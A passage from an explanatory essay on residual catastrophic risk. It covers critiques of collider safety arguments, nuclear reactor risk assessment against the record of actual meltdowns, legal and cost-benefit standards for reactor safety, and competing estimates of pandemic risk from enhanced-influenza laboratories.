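| British policy on radioactive waste, scaled up to the world's population | well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year |
| The same policy, counting future generations | well below 10⁻²² per year |

Kent favoured the stricter standards. He rejected the comparison with asteroids because an unavoidable natural risk does not normally justify imposing an avoidable one on other people. He conceded that his limits might be too strict given the benefits of research, but argued that physicists should then defend the risk as worth taking instead of calling it negligible. His limits may also be unusable in practice because, according to the formula, hardly any argument could be reliable enough to show that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵.

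His advice on procedure is easier to follow. He wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. CERN only partly met this standard in 2008. Five people wrote its safety report. Four of them worked in CERN's own theory division, and one of the five, Mangano, had also co-written the study the report relied on most. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that CERN never presented this group as independent, although it had presented its 2003 panel that way. According to CERN's *Safety of the LHC*, the members of the committee that reviewed the report were external scientists. None of this is evidence of a mistake, and people who understand the physics well enough to check it usually have some interest in seeing the experiment run.

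### When checking is worth more than another safeguard

Once the stated risk is below P(X|not A) × P(not A), money usually does more good if it pays for checking the argument than for new safeguards. In the example, that product is one in ten million, so a world of eight billion people faces about 800 expected deaths from a possible flaw in the argument, compared with eight from the stated risk. A new safeguard that cuts the stated risk tenfold would prevent about seven expected deaths, while a review that catches half of all serious flaws would prevent about 400.

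Safeguards that would work even if the argument were wrong are an exception, because they reduce P(X|not A). For example, Kent suggested that RHIC could have begun with cautious experiments to test physicists' understanding before running at full power.

Checking a safety argument also takes much less work than building a collider. Giddings and Mangano's project took nine months. Ord and colleagues recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations and that others try to reach the same result from different theories. They also suggest appointing a "red team" to argue that the experiment is dangerous and a "blue team" to assess the risk objectively, with the teams taking turns to criticise each other's work. They believe that such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. Each further check will help less, however, because more of the remaining flaws will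 be ones that every reviewer shares. And a review prevents deaths only if the laboratory is willing to cancel or change the experiment when somebody finds a flaw.

Ord and colleagues also suggest testing a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents. If the method that predicts one great disaster in a million years also predicts a minor accident every decade, a few decades of records will show whether it is roughly right. The collider's risk estimates could not be tested this way, because nobody expected smaller accidents of the same kind to precede a catastrophe.

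## Nuclear power: predicted accidents, actual meltdowns and acceptable risk

Predictions about nuclear accidents can be compared with actual accidents, unlike predictions about the collider. In 1975 engineers predicted how often a reactor core would melt, and five cores at power stations have melted since. Nuclear law also has unusually explicit rules about how much of the remaining risk people have to accept and when a power company may stop paying to reduce it.

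Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fuel keeps giving off heat, about 6% of the full-power level just after shutdown and roughly 0.5% a day later. In a large reactor, 6% is nearly 200 megawatts. Unless water carries that heat away, the fuel will melt within hours, so much of reactor safety consists of keeping pumps running.

### Event trees and fault trees

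The first official estimate of the risk was little more than a guess. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that if a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and the backup systems also failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the commission conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

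Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accidents will happen by combining the failure rates of components and operators, which engineers can observe. It uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a power cut, and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safeguard and traces it back to the faults that could cause it. Engineers add the probabilities of rare faults if any one of them is enough to cause the failure, and multiply the probabilities if all the faults have to occur and are independent.

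Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year, and has two diesel generators as a backup. The fault tree for the backup works like this:

1. Each diesel fails to start 2% of the time and is out of service for repairs 1% of the time. Either is enough to stop it, so each diesel is unavailable about 3% of the time.
2. The chance that both are unavailable for separate reasons is 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009.
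3. Contaminated fuel stops both diesels one time in 1,000. Adding this gives a total of 0.0019.

The plant also has a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam and needs only batteries for its controls. The pump fails 5% of the time. If it works, there is still a 10% chance that engineers can't restore power before the batteries run out. Two paths through the event tree end with a melted core:

| Path after outside power fails | Calculation | Core melts per million years |
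|---|---|---|
| Both diesels fail, and so does the steam-driven pump | 0.05 × 0.0019 × 0.05 | 4.8 |
| Both diesels fail and the pump works, but power does not return in time | 0.05 × 0.0019 × 0.95 × 0.1 | 9.0 |
| Total | | 13.8 |

This comes to one core melt in about 73,000 years. The contaminated fuel accounts for more than half of that frequency, although contamination is much rarer than a fault in a single diesel generator.

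A full assessment adds up the probabilities of thousands of such paths, which may begin with a burst pipe, a fire or an earthquake. Analysts use further trees to estimate whether the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, would hold, and how many people a leak would harm. The total leaves out any path that the analysts did not think of.

### The prediction of 1975

The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in October 1975, was the first full assessment of this kind. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission led it. The study examined two American plants in detail and estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). It predicted that most melts would kill few or no people outside the plant.

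The executive summary was much bolder. It put the chance that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill a thousand people at about the same level as the chance that a meteorite would. According to the NRC's own history, limited data made the calculations uncertain, and the summary's confident tone hid this. Critics attacked the study so strongly that in 1977 the NRC asked an outside group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it.

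Lewis's group could not tell whether the study's estimates were too high or too low, but it thought the study had greatly understated their margins of error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. It also agreed that the peer review had been inadequate and that nobody should rely uncritically on the absolute figures.

Two months later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape. Misled by their instruments, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. The containment held, and very little radiation escaped. The study was more useful for identifying weak points than for its overall risk estimates. It had not predicted this exact sequence, but it had found that small leaks and human mistakes were more likely to melt a core than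 the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been designers' main concern until then.

### What the accident record can establish

In April 1986 operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lost control of a reactor during a test. Its power surged, and explosions tore it open. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the World Health Organization later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. In March 2011 three reactor cores melted at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan after a tsunami.

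By late 2026 the world's power reactors had run for about 21,000 reactor-years. The observed rate of accidents depends on what one counts:

| What counts | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents worldwide | 3 | 21,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | 21,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Accidents, including three that melted only a little fuel | 6 | 21,000 | 1 in 3,500 |
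| Major accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Prediction of 1975 | | | 1 in 20,000 |

(The three smaller accidents were at Fermi 1, near Detroit, in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.)

At the predicted rate, the world should have had about one accident by now. Five cores have melted, but the same wave caused three of those meltdowns, so the five meltdowns count as three independent events. If accidents are independent, the chance of three or more was 9%, which is evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it. Treating the five cores as independent would put the chance of five or more at only 0.4% and wrongly lead someone to reject the prediction. The number of cores is still useful for estimating the total damage.

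Three events are also too few to estimate the accident rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 34,000 to one in 2,400 reactor-years. The study set out to describe only American reactors, and for those its prediction gives a 22% chance of at least one accident so far. But its defenders claimed success too early. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology* named after the study's report number, compared the prediction with experience and concluded that the prediction could not be too low. Investigators did not yet know how much of the core at Three Mile Island had melted.

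All these calculations also treat reactors as if they had stayed the same. The Chernobyl reactor belonged to a Soviet type that became unstable at low power and had no full containment, so its explosion is weak evidence about American reactors. After Three Mile Island, American companies redesigned control rooms and trained operators on simulators, which probably made a repeat less likely. However, people can say after any accident that they have fixed its cause, and if they drop each accident from the count for that reason, the count will always be zero.

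The record since Fukushima is too short to show whether reactors have become safer. Reactors have since run for about 6,600 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one melt per 2,200 reactor-years. Even at the old rate of one per 7,000, there was a 39% chance of getting this far without one. Westinghouse calculates that its AP1000 reactor would have about one core melt in 2 million reactor-years. Confirming that by experience would take about 6 million reactor-years without a melt, and the argument behind such a low figure may also be wrong.

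Near misses provide more data. Since 1979 the NRC has looked for events that went part of the way to a meltdown, and has estimated the chance that each would have gone the rest of the way. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 0.6% chance of core damage. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check, but it works poorly for an accident that skips the early stages and defeats every safeguard at once.

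### Common-cause failure at Fukushima

The Fukushima accident began like the example above. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut every outside power line to the plant. The three reactors that were running shut down, and the backup diesel generators started.

Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea. The owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of 5.7 metres. Water flooded the basements, which held most of the diesel generators, the switchboards that distributed their power and many of the batteries. The plant had more than a dozen diesel generators, but only one kept supplying power. Over the next four days the cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted.

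A common cause like this flood can add more to the predicted risk than all other causes combined. In the earlier example, suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the outside power, disables both diesels and ruins the batteries. The predicted rate rises from one core melt in 73,000 years to about one in 1,000. Adding a third diesel in the same basement would not help.

Redundancy protects against a common cause of failure only when that cause affects the backups differently. The diesel generator that survived was air-cooled, so it did not depend on pumps by the sea, and it stood on higher ground than the others. Its power saved reactors 5 and 6. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but also shut down safely, because its builders had placed it nearly 15 metres above the sea.

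TEPCO's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions behind this figure and asked for more research instead of building defences. The path was therefore missing partly because of a failure of engineering imagination and partly because managers decided that the evidence did not justify spending money on defences.

### Where courts have drawn the line

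Since no assessment can reduce the risk to zero, opponents of nuclear power asked courts whether a government may license a reactor at all. In a strict early ruling in Germany, an administrative court in Freiburg blocked a reactor at Wyhl in 1977 because it had no outer shell to contain a bursting pressure vessel, although engineers considered such a burst extremely unlikely.

The country's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, took a different view in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). A farmer who lived within a mile of the site had challenged the licence for a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes plutonium as it runs. The law required "every necessary precaution" in light of existing science and technology. The judges held that the state may license a plant even if nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty. But the probability of an accident must be as low as possible,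 and the greater the possible harm, the lower it must be.

The court placed the limit at "practical reason". If experts, using the best current knowledge, can exclude an accident for all practical purposes, the remaining uncertainty comes from the limits of human understanding. No one can escape it, so all citizens must bear it as a burden of living in society. German lawyers call this *Restrisiko*, or residual risk.

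The judges set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. They argued that rigid standards would hold back safety, because engineers keep learning and regulators have to keep up with them. This is sensible, but it leaves much of the decision to the experts and officials who judge which risks practical reason excludes. Fukushima shows the danger, since TEPCO's managers presumably thought they were being practical about the risk of a tsunami. The court did add that the legislature has a duty to act again if new dangers become apparent. The reactor at Kalkar never went into operation.

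American law gives money a more explicit role. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule for "backfits", changes that it orders at plants that already have a licence. An order had to increase safety substantially, and the benefit had to justify the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that the law never allowed the NRC to consider cost. In the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a federal appeals court divided the law into two tiers:

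- The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public. It may not consider cost when it decides what this requires or when it enforces it.
- The NRC may order improvements beyond adequate protection. For these it may consider cost, and may even apply a strict cost-benefit test.

The court said adequate protection "almost certainly will not" mean zero risk. It struck down the 1985 rule because the NRC had planned to weigh costs when setting the level of adequate protection, not just when requiring more than that level. The judges agreed with the NRC's predecessor, which said in 1973 that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". The NRC then rewrote the rule. According to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989), the court upheld the new version.

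The ruling doesn't explain how regulators can choose a level of protection that leaves some risk without considering cost. If cost were irrelevant, it is hard to see why they should accept any risk they could still reduce. In practice they rely on engineering judgement. The law clearly distinguishes the two tiers, but the NRC may decide case by case what adequate protection requires, and therefore where the line between them falls.

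Britain has one duty instead of two tiers. Employers must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and may stop only when it can show that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

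British law requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so a measure that costs somewhat more than its benefit is still compulsory. The law does not define "grossly". At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, nuclear inspectors suggested that spending should go up to about twice the benefit where the risk to the public is low, and about ten times where it is high.

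### From legal rules to dollars

In 1986 the NRC adopted goals for how safe nuclear plants should be. A plant should increase nearby residents' existing risks of accidental death and of death from cancer by no more than 0.1% each. An American's chance of accidental death was about one in 2,000 a year, so the first goal allows about one death a year per 2 million nearby residents. Deaths this rare are hard to calculate, so the NRC also uses a simpler benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years.

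For upgrades beyond adequate protection, the NRC compares the cost with the radiation dose avoided. It adds up doses in person-rem. One person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. A chest X-ray delivers about a hundredth of a rem. In 2022 the NRC valued each person-rem avoided at 5,200 dollars. It calculated this by multiplying 9 million dollars, the value it used for preventing one death, by 5.8 in 10,000, its estimate of the chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer.

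Suppose the NRC is considering a new pump for a plant with 20 years left to run:

1. A severe accident would expose the surrounding population to 5 million person-rem.
2. The pump would cut the chance of that accident from two to one in 100,000 a year. This avoids an average of 50 person-rem a year, or 1,000 over 20 years.
3. At 5,200 dollars each, 1,000 person-rem are worth 5.2 million dollars.
4. If the pump costs 4 million dollars, the price is 4,000 dollars per person-rem and it passes. If it costs 15 million, the price is 15,000 dollars per person-rem and it fails.

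The NRC's analysts also count property damage. If the accident would destroy $20 billion of property, the pump saves another $200,000 a year on average, which brings the total benefit to $9.2 million. Discounting future benefits at 3% a year reduces this to $6.8 million, so the $15 million pump still fails the NRC's test. Under the British test with a factor of ten, the plant's owner would have to spend up to $68 million, and so would have to buy the pump.

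After Fukushima, NRC staff proposed adding filters to the vents of 31 American reactors with containments similar to those in Japan, so that operators could release pressure in an accident without releasing most of the radioactive material. Each filter would have cost about 15 million dollars. The measurable benefits did not cover the cost, so the staff appealed to defence in depth, arguing that the calculation left out important uncertainties. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents but not filters, and in 2015 they ended work on a rule that might have required filters.

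The NRC did not apply the test to other upgrades. In 2012 it ordered every plant to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the fuel if the installed equipment failed. It justified this order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. American companies spent around 4 billion dollars responding to Fukushima, or about 40 million per reactor.

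Whether the upgrades were good value depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody knows. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about 190 billion dollars. If a reactor has a one in 100,000 chance per year of such an accident, the expected loss over 20 years is 38 million dollars, and the upgrades would barely pay for themselves even if they removed the risk entirely. If the chance is one in 10,000, they would pay for themselves by removing about a tenth of the risk. The accident record isn't enough to distinguish reliably between these two probabilities. This uncertainty gives regulators a reason to keep some protections outside the cost-benefit test, although it also makes it easier for them to order expensive ones without good evidence.

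Regulators can also decide not to require protection against newly identified hazards. By 2019 most plant operators had recalculated the floods and earthquakes their plants might face, and some of the new estimates exceeded what the builders had planned for. The NRC's staff had drafted a rule requiring plants to protect their emergency equipment against the new hazards. The commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement because the majority did not consider it necessary for adequate protection.

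### Germany's decision to stop accepting the risk

In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. Within months of the Fukushima accident, it closed eight of them and passed a law to close the rest by the end of 2022. A gas shortage delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

Merkel, who trained as a physicist, explained her reasons to parliament in June 2011. She said that people could accept the residual risk only if they were convinced that, as far as people can judge, it would never materialise. She had accepted it before Fukushima, but stopped after seeing a technologically advanced country fail to control it. In effect, she thought that practical reason could no longer exclude a major accident.

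Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reviewed the country's nuclear plants in spring 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and found them fairly robust. Germany also does not face tsunamis like Japan's. But Fukushima was evidence about how well experts recognise the limits of their knowledge, which matters for every reactor. Some members of an ethics commission that advised the government thought no benefit could justify a possible catastrophe, while others wanted to weigh it against the alternatives. They agreed on closing the plants because they believed Germany could replace nuclear power with something less dangerous.

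In 2016 the Constitutional Court largely upheld the law, though it ordered compensation for some of the companies' losses. It accepted that parliament could respond to the accident in Japan without new evidence of danger in Germany. *Kalkar* had allowed the state to impose residual risk on its citizens, but had not required it to do so forever. Critics asked why Germany would go on accepting the risk for another 11 years if it was unacceptable. The government could answer that closing every plant overnight would have caused blackouts and other harm, but it would then be conceding that the risk has to be weighed against other harms.

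The strongest case against the phase-out is the harm done by the power sources that replaced the reactors. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the closed reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports made up most of the difference, and they put the cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from early deaths caused by fossil fuel pollution. An earlier version of the paper estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year.

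If all 17 German reactors had major accidents at the worldwide rate of one in 7,000 reactor-years, the country would have one about every 400 years. To kill as many people as the extra pollution, each accident would have to cause roughly 450,000 deaths, over a hundred times the World Health Organization's figure for Chernobyl. Even if the true accident rate were much higher, accidents would still kill fewer people than the pollution.

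Nuclear accidents also force people from their homes. More than 150,000 people left the area around Fukushima, and the prefecture attributes over 2,300 deaths, mostly of old people, to the strain of evacuation and displacement. A similar accident in Germany could empty a city. The pollution estimate also depends on coal replacing the lost nuclear power, and it shrinks as wind and solar power replace coal. Still, Germany could have closed coal plants first and reactors later. By closing reactors first, it avoided the residual risk of an accident but accepted a larger and more predictable risk from coal pollution for several years, spread across so many people that individual victims could not be identified.

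### American rules in 2025 and 2026

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to license reactors faster and rewrite its regulations. By September 2026 the NRC had almost finished proposing the new rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

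One proposal the NRC released on 1 July 2026 would remove a half-century-old rule on how far American plants must reduce radiation doses. Plants must keep doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that operators therefore have to keep trying to reduce doses that are already legal. The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", under which measures become stricter as a worker's expected dose rises. Plants would no longer have a general duty to reduce doses that are already below the limit as far as they reasonably can.

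ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that each unit of radiation adds the same risk of cancer however small the dose. This is hard to test at low doses because radiation causes such a small share of cancers. In the proposed rule, the NRC argues that the model can make plants overly cautious at low doses and that its new approach would be less subjective. But the dose limits, which the NRC is keeping, rest on the same model, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

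McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, notes that too much caution can do harm, since a worker in a respirator and full protective clothing may suffer heat stress worse than a low dose of radiation. But she is concerned that the limit for workers would stay at 5 rem a year, when international experts recommend an average of 2. Average doses have been well below 5 rem under ALARA.

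On the NRC's estimate of 5.8 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, a worker who received the limit of 5 rem every year for 30 years would have about a 9% chance of dying from a cancer caused by the radiation. Few workers come near that dose, and Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that existing plants would not have to change their programmes. But the limit alone would protect workers poorly if competition gave companies a reason to let doses rise toward it.

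The same proposal would raise a separate standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year for a hypothetical person living at the plant's boundary. Real neighbours live farther away and would receive less. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists would rather improve ALARA than abolish it. He told McDermott that its opponents wrongly believe it requires the lowest possible dose at any cost, although the word "reasonably" already allows trade-offs.

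Rejecting the linear model at low doses would also mean that fewer upgrades passed the NRC's test. A collective dose of 5 million person-rem could mean 5 million people receiving one rem each. If the NRC decided that such doses did little or no harm, the calculated benefit of preventing an accident would fall.

In October 2026 the NRC also finalised a rule that lets companies support a licence application with data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already tested. Applicants must still identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

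In November the NRC announced a narrower role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts established by Congress. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on important safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. This makes sense if reviewers have been wasting time on standard designs. But the reactors at Fukushima were of a familiar American design, and the fatal mistake was underestimating the height of a tsunami at that site. The new rule still lets the committee examine emerging safety issues, so its value will depend partly on whether anyone recognises the next such mistake in time.

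## Laboratories that handle pathogens able to cause pandemics

A laboratory can be as reliable as a nuclear reactor and still be far more dangerous. Radiation from a reactor accident thins out with distance, but an escaped virus can multiply, so one infected worker could start a pandemic.

Laboratories follow one of four biosafety levels, depending on what they handle. Level 1 covers microbes that do not make healthy people ill, and level 2 covers germs such as *Salmonella*. Level 3 is for serious diseases that spread through the air, such as tuberculosis, so air flows into the room and leaves through filters. At level 4, for diseases such as Ebola, staff usually wear sealed suits with their own air supply. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that there were 38 level 4 laboratories worldwide around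 2010 and 1,362 level 3 laboratories in the United States in 2008.

### The record of infections and escapes

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found reports of 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died, and of 16 pathogen escapes. Half of the infections involved a single type of *Salmonella*, and 69% were caused by procedural errors, such as mishandling a sample or wearing the wrong protective equipment. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to 2024 and counts 712 infections.

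*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) focuses on the most dangerous pathogens and lists 71 incidents, a few of them deliberate. Most of the incidents harmed nobody outside the laboratory. The table shows some exceptions from the two lists.

| Year | Place | Pathogen | Harm outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Unknown | Influenza | Millions of infections worldwide |
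| 1979 | Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union | Anthrax from a weapons plant | More than 100 deaths |
| 2004 | Beijing | SARS | Up to 11 infections and one death |
| 2019 | Lanzhou, China | *Brucella* from a vaccine plant | 10,528 infections |

The 1977 influenza was a strain from about 1950 that had since disappeared. People almost certainly reintroduced it, but nobody knows whether it came from a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial or a weapons programme. Most people over 20 had some immunity, which limited the damage.

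Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, caught smallpox in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus and apparently never went into it. She died in September. Official investigators thought the virus had probably travelled through a duct, but a court later acquitted the university of breaking safety law. The route is still uncertain, and anyone drawing up a fault tree of the laboratory could easily have left it out.

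The cause of the 2007 accident at Pirbright, in southern England, is much clearer. Two laboratories there worked with foot-and-mouth virus, which is devastating to cattle and pigs but almost harmless to people. Staff treated the waste water twice because they knew that the first treatment did not destroy all the virus. The pipes between the two stages were old, nobody had inspected or maintained them properly, and they very probably leaked. The virus reached nearby farms, officials had herds slaughtered, and Britain lost meat exports for months. The second treatment was a safeguard, but it could not destroy virus that leaked out before reaching it.

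Both reviews warn that many accidents never become public. Blacksell and colleagues say their list could be "the tip of the iceberg". Workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing money, and an infection picked up at work can look like one from the community. Manheim and Lewis describe an anonymous Belgian survey covering 2007 to 2012 that found between 74 and 95 infections in addition to the three already public. At least 19 of the infections it found involved pathogens from the second most dangerous of four classes.

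Reporting is compulsory in Canada. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) records 361 confirmed exposures from 2016 to 2022. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes only nine exposures that led to infections.

### An estimate for enhanced influenza

In 2011 two research teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one of the teams. The researchers wanted to learn whether the natural virus could start a human pandemic. H5N1 rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed nearly 60% of those with a confirmed infection.

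The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of such work. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, reason as follows:

1. American level 3 laboratories working with the most strictly regulated pathogens had four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year). This is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
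2. The chance that an infected worker starts a global outbreak is between 5% and 60%. The simulation by Merler and colleagues put it at about 10 to 20%.
3. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% to 0.12% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
4. Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. If the new virus killed between 1% and 60% of the people it infected, between 17 million and 1.6 billion would die.
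5. The expected loss is therefore between about 1,700 and 1.9 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded along the way and gave 2,000 to 1.4 million. (They also printed 2 million as the smallest death toll in step 4, but their inputs give 17 million.)

At the low end, a laboratory would cause a pandemic about once in 10,000 years, and its staff could spend whole careers there without seeing an infection. Nuclear power has had major accidents at a similar rate, about one in 7,000 reactor-years. If every reactor accident killed 4,000 people, the higher estimate for Chernobyl, the expected loss would be about 0.6 deaths per reactor-year. The laboratory's expected loss is 3,000 times greater because a pandemic would kill far more people. A good safety record provides little reassurance, since a hundred laboratory-years without an escape show only that the annual rate is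 probably below 3%.

The calculation could overstate or understate the risk. It may overstate it because most work on enhanced influenza takes place in laboratories with more protection than level 3 requires, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. The 0.2% may also be too high for influenza, because the American laboratories reported no accidental infections with viruses between 2004 and 2010. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels, which makes the infection rate too low. Some countries also have weaker standards, and the estimate leaves out theft and deliberate release.

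### Fouchier's estimate and the reply

Fouchier published a far lower estimate for his own laboratory. He counted workers instead of laboratories and found no known viral infections in about 70,000 worker-years. He then divided the risk by ten for his laboratory's extra containment and lowered it further for vaccines and antiviral drugs. In NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015), the arms-control specialist Lynn Klotz quotes his conclusion that an infection would happen "less frequently than once every 1 million years". Fouchier argued that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker 100 times less likely to pass the virus on, and that quarantine would reduce that chance another 100-fold.

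| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Less than 1 in a million |
| Chance that an infection spreads widely | 5% to 60% | The same range divided by 10,000 |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | About 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 800 | Less than 1 in 17 billion |

The infection rates differ by a factor of 2,000 and the chances of onward spread by a factor of 10,000, so the final estimates are about 20 million times apart. Most of that gap comes from three round numbers, one factor of 10 and two of 100, that Fouchier chose without supporting data.

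Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, challenge each step of Fouchier's calculation. His worker-years include everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, at every biosafety level, however rarely they went in. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which recorded hours worked at biosafety level 3, had three infections in 634,500 hours, or about one per 100 full-time years. Many workers in the American records were already vaccinated, so reducing the rate again for vaccination counts the benefit twice.

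They also think that drugs and a well-matched vaccine would make an infected person five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Treatment and quarantine work only if somebody notices the infection before it spreads. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless or uncontaminated, so the people who received it had no reason to take precautions. A mistake like this is a common-cause failure, because it defeats containment, vaccination and quarantine together. Multiplying the factors for each safeguard doesn't account for such failures.

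Fouchier also argued that his viruses had adapted to ferrets and were probably less dangerous to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that this adaptation would weaken the case for making them. If only a quarter of the viruses that spread among ferrets are also dangerous to people, the risk falls by three quarters but is still very high, and health officials who use the ferret results to identify threats will be wrong three times out of four.

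The reply is convincing about Fouchier's estimate, though it does not make the higher one precise. As with the collider, the chance that Fouchier's argument is wrong matters more than the risk it estimates. Someone could be 99% sure that he is right and still worry, because a 1% chance that the true risk is at the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range implies an expected loss of about 17 deaths per laboratory-year. That is hundreds of times more than Fouchier's figures imply even for the deadliest pandemic.

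### Choices for funders

American nuclear regulators valued a death at 9 million dollars. At that value, an expected loss of 1,700 deaths per laboratory-year amounts to about 15 billion dollars, while Fouchier's figures imply a loss of less than a million dollars. A funder who accepts the higher estimate should pay for almost any improvement in containment, while one who accepts Fouchier's has little reason to pay for more.

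Most laboratory infections come from procedural errors, so better buildings would not prevent most accidents. Training, checks on material before it leaves, and regular blood tests for workers may reduce the risk more. Blood tests have revealed infections that nobody had noticed.

Having fewer laboratories reduces the risk roughly in proportion, provided the remaining ones do not take on all the work. After Parker's death, countries destroyed or gave up their smallpox stocks until only two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, officially kept the virus. In 2014, though, staff moving a laboratory at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found forgotten vials of it in cold storage, which shows that closing laboratories works only if people know what the laboratories have stored.

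Safer experiments could replace some of the dangerous ones. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) applies the Nuremberg Code's rule that medical research may risk human life only if the benefits are great enough and no safer method could provide them. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that the money for dangerous experiments could instead pay for other influenza research, such as work on vaccines. An assessment of a dangerous experiment should therefore count only the benefits it adds to those of the best alternative.

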